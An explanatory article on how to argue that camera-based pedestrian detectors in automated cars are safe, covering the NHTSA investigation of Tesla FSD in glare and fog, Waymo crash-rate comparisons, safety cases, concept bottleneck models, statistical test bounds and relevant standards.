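Far less public evidence is available for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but which the driver must supervise. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Elon Musk's reason at the time, quoted by Jalopnik, was that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal.

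In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into four crashes in which FSD was on and the car had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By March 2026 the count had risen to nine incidents, with one death and one injury, and the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have shown the fault. The agency is also examining six more incidents that may be related.

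Much of the analysis concerns Tesla's "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor that should notice when the cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver. The alleged defect is that it fails to do so, or does so too late. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the investigation's first phase, reports that in the crashes reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Its general conclusion is more cautious, saying that the data "raise concerns" about the system. NHTSA hasn't found that the cars have a safety defect in the legal sense.

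Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed other crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Software could have kept a record of a vehicle that FSD lost, because the vehicle had been recognisable to the cameras at some point. If FSD never detected the vehicle, only a better detector, another sensor or a lower speed could help.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened the second phase, it had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's opening summary for that phase, extended the agency's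 concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated".

FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, relaying a Reuters report, reports Tesla's position that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The investigators have asked for the tests behind that claim. Even if Tesla is right about glare, reading the sensor more directly can't recover light that dust or fog has blocked.

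Tesla has claimed more in its advertising than in its formal answers. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, NHTSA quoted a post in which Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one in which Musk said that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asked Tesla whether each statement matched what the system had been designed to do and what it had done in tests. A driver who believed either post would have little reason to take over in fog.

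The same letter asks how a 2024 update came to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. It also asks for records related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that some people at Tesla saw value in radar, but outsiders can't tell how much, or in what conditions, without seeing the document.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer a question about updates that reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Fewer false alarms can mean more missed hazards, and the agency asked Tesla to describe any such trade-off.

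The inquiry was still an engineering analysis on 20 October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) listed no recall from it. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an upgrade of this kind means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant problem. The agency may still close the case without finding a defect.

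In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to selected drivers. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports Tesla's claims of "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and better handling of speed in bad weather. The figure apparently refers to how often drivers have to intervene. Performance in glare and dust could stay the same despite a large overall improvement, because such conditions make up a small share of driving. The new version also has a different vision encoder, so evidence about which features the old one used may no longer apply.

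### What "engaged" means in a crash report

Most of the nine incidents reached NHTSA through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Companies must report a fatal crash involving a driver-assistance system if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). At motorway speeds a car covers about 900 metres in that time, so the driver could have taken over well before the collision.

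Lambert describes a crash in New Jersey in August 2026 where a Tesla crossed a grass median, hit a tree and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. Police reported that the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", but other parts of the report were redacted. The published information doesn't show whether the cameras missed the edge of the road, the software planned a bad path or the driver turned the wheel. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same difficulty with redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

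On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California, past cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver, who has the most at stake, reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, nobody had independently confirmed his account, though the car's logs could. Investigators haven't established that confusing lights or any other visual problem played a part.

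The nine incidents can't be used to calculate an incident rate for FSD in poor visibility, partly because the count may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported as a result. A rate would also require the distance driven with FSD in fog, glare and dust. The July letter asks for monthly mileage by driving mode, but that wouldn't show how much of the driving was in fog.

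Crash counts for Tesla's driverless Cybercab also come without mileage, so nobody can tell whether they are high or low. A Vietnamese news article, Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), reports eight crashes in federal data published on 16 November 2026. Four involved cars without a driver in Austin, all at under 8 km/h and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, one of them at 85 km/h in Philadelphia, and Tesla withheld its descriptions of what happened. Comparing the two groups' speeds would be particularly misleading because the cars operated in different places and under different supervision.

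### Crash rates for driverless fleets

The strongest published comparison of a driverless fleet with human drivers comes from Waymo, a robotaxi operator. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers only miles driven with no human behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It uses police records to estimate how often human drivers crash on surface streets in the same areas, and adjusts for unreported injury crashes.

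Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark for human drivers, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 85% less frequent. The researchers work for Waymo, and the adjustment for unreported human crashes involves judgement. But a modest error in that adjustment could not explain differences this large.

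Waymo's crash rates apply to the places and roads that its fleet used. The comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways, and none of the four cities has regular snow. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate and can withdraw them in bad conditions, whereas nobody did this for the human drivers in the police records. If the crash rate is low partly because the cars stay out of fog, passengers still benefit, but the rate isn't evidence that the cars recognise people in fog.

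Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles of driving to show whether a fleet's death rate is below the US average. Even with no deaths over that distance, the fleet's true rate could be as high as 5.3 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence (3 ÷ 56.7 million). The US average for all driving is about 1.2, and showing a rate below that would take roughly 250 million miles without a death.

An overall crash rate can hide poor performance in one condition, just as overall recall can. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles and has 100 crashes, or 2 per million miles. If half a million of those miles and 5 of those crashes were in fog, the rate in fog was 10 per million miles, compared with 1.9 in clear weather. Including the fog miles raises the overall rate only from 1.9 to 2. With only 5 crashes, the true rate in fog could lie anywhere between about 3 and 23 per million miles.

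Even a reliable rate for each type of weather wouldn't identify the features the detector uses. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, so one sensor can compensate for a shortcut in another. The planning software may slow the car near crossings, other drivers may swerve, and most of the time nobody steps into the road. In a city where people nearly always use crossings, a car with detector B could have an excellent record for years.

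### What the logs would have to contain

A crash report describes the outcome, but the same collision can start with an error at any stage of the driving system. To trace the error, investigators need precisely timestamped records from each stage for the seconds before impact.

| Logged data | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Camera images and other raw sensor data | Whether the object was visible, and from what distance |
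| All boxes with their scores, including discarded ones | Whether the detector missed the object or the threshold removed it |
| Each object's class and position over time | Whether the software lost or reclassified something it had found |
| Planned path and braking commands | Whether the planner reacted to a correct detection |
| Alerts and the driver's actions | Whether a warning came early enough to use |
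| Exact software version and network weights | Whether engineers can run the same network again |

In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for much of this, including video, vehicle logs, drawings of the planned path and the time between the last visibility alert and each crash. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For the monitor, it requests the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the number of training images with fog, glare or dust. The agency could use these answers to work out whether the conditions in which the monitor failed were rare or common in its training data.

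The logs still wouldn't show which visual feature was responsible, so engineers have to alter the recorded images and run them through the same network. Suppose a detector gave a pedestrian in low sun a score of 0.22, below a threshold of 0.30, and the car didn't brake. If the score rises to 0.65 when software removes the glare from the pedestrian's outline, but stays near 0.22 when it removes the same amount of glare from the road beside them, the lost outline is the likely cause. If pasting a crossing under the pedestrian's feet also raises the score to 0.60, the detector was using the surroundings as a shortcut too, even though the crash looked like a problem with sunlight.

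A reconstructed crash is only one example, and editing the recording introduces the same uncertainties as other altered images. Engineers would have to repeat the test on other recordings, including near misses and ordinary drives in which the detector succeeded. For that comparison, a company needs to store more than its crash recordings. It also needs a sample of uneventful driving in the same glare, with the pedestrians labelled independently of the detector under test.

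## Combining the evidence into a safety argument

A developer has to show why test results, such as those from edited photographs, network probes, simulated fog and drives towards a mannequin, together justify putting a car on the road. Developers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, evidence under each branch and assumptions noted beside the branches.

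For the claim "pedestrians are detected throughout the ODD", the first level of the tree might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the people and conditions the car will meet | Expert review, accident data | It mentions only upright pedestrians |
| The test data represent the ODD and have correct labels | Counts by condition, label checks | Annotators couldn't see some people in fog |
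| The detector finds enough pedestrians in every condition | Independent encounters in real conditions | Thousands of frames show the same few people |
| Detection doesn't depend on shortcuts | Edited images, erased concepts | Nobody thought to test the relevant cue |
| The vehicle reacts in time | Track tests, closed-loop simulation | The tests used only one kind of clothing |
| The system notices when its view is too poor | Tests of part-based and other monitors, field records | The monitor fails in the same fog as the detector |

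The main claim can also fail because a sub-claim is missing. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) wanted to show that a detector's boxes always cover the whole pedestrian. They started from two premises: the training data faithfully represent the ODD, and in those data, each predicted box always covers the labelled box once it is made 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall. When they translated the argument into formal logic, the conclusion didn't follow, because no premise stated that the labelled box contains the pedestrian. Some methods calculate confidence in a main claim from confidence in its premises, and they could have given this argument 100% despite the missing premise. The researchers therefore treat such figures as upper bounds.

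### A network that predicts concepts first

The sub-claim about shortcuts is hard to support because an ordinary detector produces no explanation of its output. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) addressed this by using a concept bottleneck model. Like the monitor that Keser and colleagues built, this model bases its output only on named concepts.

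The model classifies German traffic signs for a system that hands control back to the driver at roadworks. It uses 43 yes-or-no concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A roadworks sign, for example, is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol. One network scores each concept, the software rounds the scores to 0 or 1, and a second network uses the rounded scores to identify the sign as one of 43 types.

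The safety argument has five sub-claims, about the specification, the data, the design, the measured performance and the handling of failures in operation. According to Costa de Araujo and colleagues, the concepts contribute to all of these except the data. For performance, engineers can require a minimum recall for each of the four roadworks concepts as well as for the sign. For operation, they can reject any output that breaks simple rules, such as the rule that a sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape.

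This structure made the model less accurate. Over 50 training runs, it averaged 97.3%, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network, so it made almost three times as many errors. However, its errors are easier to diagnose. The best version misclassified a single roadworks sign as a yield sign because it detected the white triangle and red border but not the symbol. Those concepts exactly describe a yield sign, so the runtime rules would not have caught this error, which is the one that matters most to this system.

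The labels leave a larger gap. The researchers assigned concepts to each type of sign, not to each photograph, so every roadworks sign has the same four concepts even if something hides the symbol. The first network could learn to recognise the type of sign from any cue and output the matching list. In a test on 12,630 images, the model never chose the wrong sign after predicting all the concepts correctly. This is good evidence about the second network, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the first one used. Engineers could find out by covering the symbol in a photograph and checking whether the model drops that concept and keeps the others.

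Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the first network is still a black box and that correlated concepts make it hard to tell whether it has learned each one. They also expect pedestrians to be much harder than signs, because a pedestrian's features are subtle and difficult to define.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

Rounding the scores guards against leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the first network scores "triangle" at 0.91 for roadworks signs and 0.97 for yield signs. The second network could use this difference to tell the signs apart without using the construction symbol, while an engineer would see only that both signs scored highly for "triangle". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball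 team in its score for "young" because this helps it predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal it.

Engineers can check for leakage by giving the second network only concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer. If the network predicts the answer better from the concepts' scores than from their true values, the scores contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

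A low leakage score can also mislead, because a model may not use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information the predicted concepts contained about the answer than their true values did. The standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 and a design called ECBM only 0.0017, but ECBM predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Other designs deliberately add a second path from the image to the answer, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that removing this path can greatly reduce accuracy. A developer whose list of concepts is incomplete may therefore have to choose between a less accurate model and one whose concepts explain only part of its answer.

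### SMIRK's case and what its averages hide

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* takes almost the opposite approach, with a safety case that covers the whole chain from hazard analysis to simulated braking but an ordinary YOLO detector that does not explain its detections. The safety case includes the 34 documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS prescribes. Its top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers split this into detecting pedestrians and rejecting other objects, then set numerical limits and traced most of them to data requirements.

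The detector was tested on 208,884 images of basic shapes and three simulated people who were not in its training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The table shows why the system needs its runtime monitor, which rejects images unlike the training data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
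| False boxes per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The monitor reduced false boxes to below the limit but increased close-range misses from 165 to 2,927. The developers concluded that the system met every requirement. They checked children separately because the detector performed worst on them.

The breakdown by figure suggests a different problem, because 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses involved the construction worker. Each figure appeared in the same scripted runs, so each accounts for roughly 29,000 of the close-range pedestrian images. The miss rate for the worker was therefore almost 9%, which is above the 7% limit. The people in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor may have rejected the worker as unfamiliar. A separate requirement for each type of pedestrian would have revealed this high miss rate, which the average concealed.

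The final tests covered braking. For the pedestrian scenarios, the developers chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of settings, enough to include every pair of settings. SMIRK braked in all 25 and hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. But the simulated road contains only what the developers put there, which they acknowledge limits the variety of non-pedestrians. A detector that responded to almost any upright figure against a green field might do well in these tests.

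### How many encounters are enough

If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the probability that it finds all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For 3,000 encounters without a miss:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001 = 0.1%

A quick approximation is 3 ÷ n. A single miss in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

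This bound applies to the average over the mixture of conditions the engineers sampled. To make a claim about each condition, they need to divide the ODD into cells. Four classes of lighting, five of weather and six of viewpoint make 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 cells. Spreading 3,000 encounters evenly would put 25 in each cell, and 25 encounters without a miss give a bound of about 11%. A bound of 0.1% in every cell requires 120 × 3,000 = 360,000 encounters without a miss.

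Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. To be 95% confident that all 120 bounds hold at once, engineers would need about 7,780 encounters per cell, or about 930,000 in total. They could fill the rarer cells with simulated encounters, but the bounds for those cells would then describe the detector's performance in the simulator.

The encounters also have to be independent, which successive video frames are not. If a detector finds a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably find the same person a tenth of a second later. For N frames with m frames per person and a correlation ρ between results for the same person, the effective sample size is approximately:

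N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 3,000 frames show 100 people for 30 frames each. If the correlation between results for the same person is 0.5, the frames are equivalent to about 194 independent encounters, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. If the results for each person are always the same, the frames are equivalent to only 100 encounters, and the bound is 3%.

SMIRK's 208,884 test images came from about 1,850 scripted pedestrian runs and a few dozen runs with basic shapes. The sample is even smaller for a claim about people of different appearance, because the runs included only three human figures.

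Using crash rates alone to prove that a highly automated car is safe would take at least 6.62 billion test kilometres, according to an estimate cited by Esen and Liao (2023) in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*. This is one reason to test components separately, but each component then needs a requirement linked to the safety of the whole vehicle.

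### Weighting errors by their effect on the vehicle

Esen and Liao work for the supplier DENSO on a car that parks itself at no more than 2.8 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in 0.56 metres, or about 2 metres if detection takes half a second. Missing a pedestrian 20 metres away for a few frames therefore does no harm. They require the detector to report the right position and speed and a large enough bounding box only for pedestrians within a stated safety distance.

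Box scores can also rank a more dangerous error above a safer one. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide, a predicted box that covers only 24 of those pixels at full height has an IoU of 0.60 and counts as correct. A box 84 pixels wide that contains the whole person has an IoU of 0.48 and counts as wrong. As Cheng, Schuster and Burton point out, a car that steers close to the edge of the predicted box could hit the first pedestrian but not the second.

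The timing of misses matters as well. A car travelling at 50 km/h has a pedestrian in its path 30 metres ahead and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the detector finds the pedestrian after half a second, the car stops with about 11 metres to spare. If it takes 1.5 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. At ten frames per second, the longer delay means 15 missed frames in a row. A detector that missed 15 scattered frames over a longer approach would make the same number of errors but might not cause a collision.

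In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find out which errors matter by placing a hypothetical object in the scene and checking whether the planner would change its action. They use the results to decide which parts of an image to examine at high resolution. On three driving datasets, the planner chose the same action as it did with full high-resolution perception in about 98% of frames. Engineers could add each pedestrian a detector missed to the planner's input, remove each false one, and sort the errors by whether the action changes. They would need independently labelled images, since the high-resolution detector can miss people too.

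These weights depend on the planner. If the car is already braking hard for one pedestrian, missing another beside them may not change what the car does, but the same miss could change it a second later if the first pedestrian steps away. Engineers should therefore also report ordinary recall, and recalculate the weights whenever the planner changes.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a working camera and detector failing to recognise a person in glare. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, verify the system in known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably small.

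ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), calls for an argument that an AI function meets its safety requirements with sufficient confidence. According to ISO, it doesn't cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. In February 2026, ISO marked the document as due for revision.

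UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, including perception and machine learning. The standard doesn't set a minimum recall for pedestrians.

None of the three requires a detector to recognise people by heads, limbs or other features that humans can name. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest, because it lists explainability as a safety-related property and calls for an analysis of causes and effects. Priyadershi et al. (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, argue that this analysis needs evidence from interventions, not just correlations. On their reading, editing an image or erasing a concept would provide such evidence, but a successful probe would not. This is their interpretation, and they acknowledge that safety standards describe outcomes without prescribing methods.

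In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published non-binding guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. The guidance combines evidence about data, training and testing with explanations suited to developers and users. In late 2025, the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.

Standards for robots near people focus on whether the machine stops reliably. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in places such as warehouses. ISO 3691-4 uses cylinders to test whether a truck detects people, so a laser scanner can pass without distinguishing a person from a post. That is sensible for a slow truck that can stop for either, but a car that braked hard for every post would be dangerous.

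### Whether the reasons matter

If a detector finds every pedestrian in 360,000 independent encounters spread over all 120 cells, there is a case for judging it by outcomes alone, because the statistical bound holds whatever features it uses. Misses injure people, and engineers can count misses far more reliably than they can identify the features behind a detection. Attribution maps can point to the wrong cue, and the traffic-sign model made almost three times as many errors as an ordinary network. Requiring human-meaningful features could lead a manufacturer to choose the detector that misses more people.

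The bound holds only for the mixture of situations in the test. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 crosses the road away from the painted stripes. Detector B, which finds people only on the stripes, then has a miss rate of 0.05% and meets a limit of 0.1%. A random sample of 3,000 encounters has about a 22% chance of containing none of the people it misses. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a town where one pedestrian in 20 crosses away from the stripes, the miss rate rises to 5%. Engineers could retest the detector for the new town only if they knew that the stripes mattered, and cells for lighting, weather and viewpoint don't record where people cross.

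Feature evidence can reveal this weakness before the car reaches the new town. Erasing the stripes from 200 photographs would show it, whereas a random sample would need about 400,000 encounters to include 200 people away from the stripes. If changes to the road, background and clothing don't affect detector A, engineers also have some reason to expect it to work where the crossings look different.

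Supporters of outcome testing can answer that detector A may also fail, since dense fog hides the outline of a head and shoulders. They can add that image edits test only the cues somebody thought of. Engineers who suspect that a detector relies on the stripes can film people away from them and count the misses. On this view, feature tests help engineers choose which outcomes to measure but can't replace the measurements.

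That answer is convincing for any situation that engineers can film often enough. But they may have only 30 real examples of a person lying on a snowy road at night, and detecting the person in all 30 still leaves a possible miss rate of almost 10%. The safety case must then rely partly on evidence that the detector uses features that remain visible in that scene. Engineers should state this reliance as an assumption in the safety case and limit the car's speed in such conditions in case the assumption is wrong.
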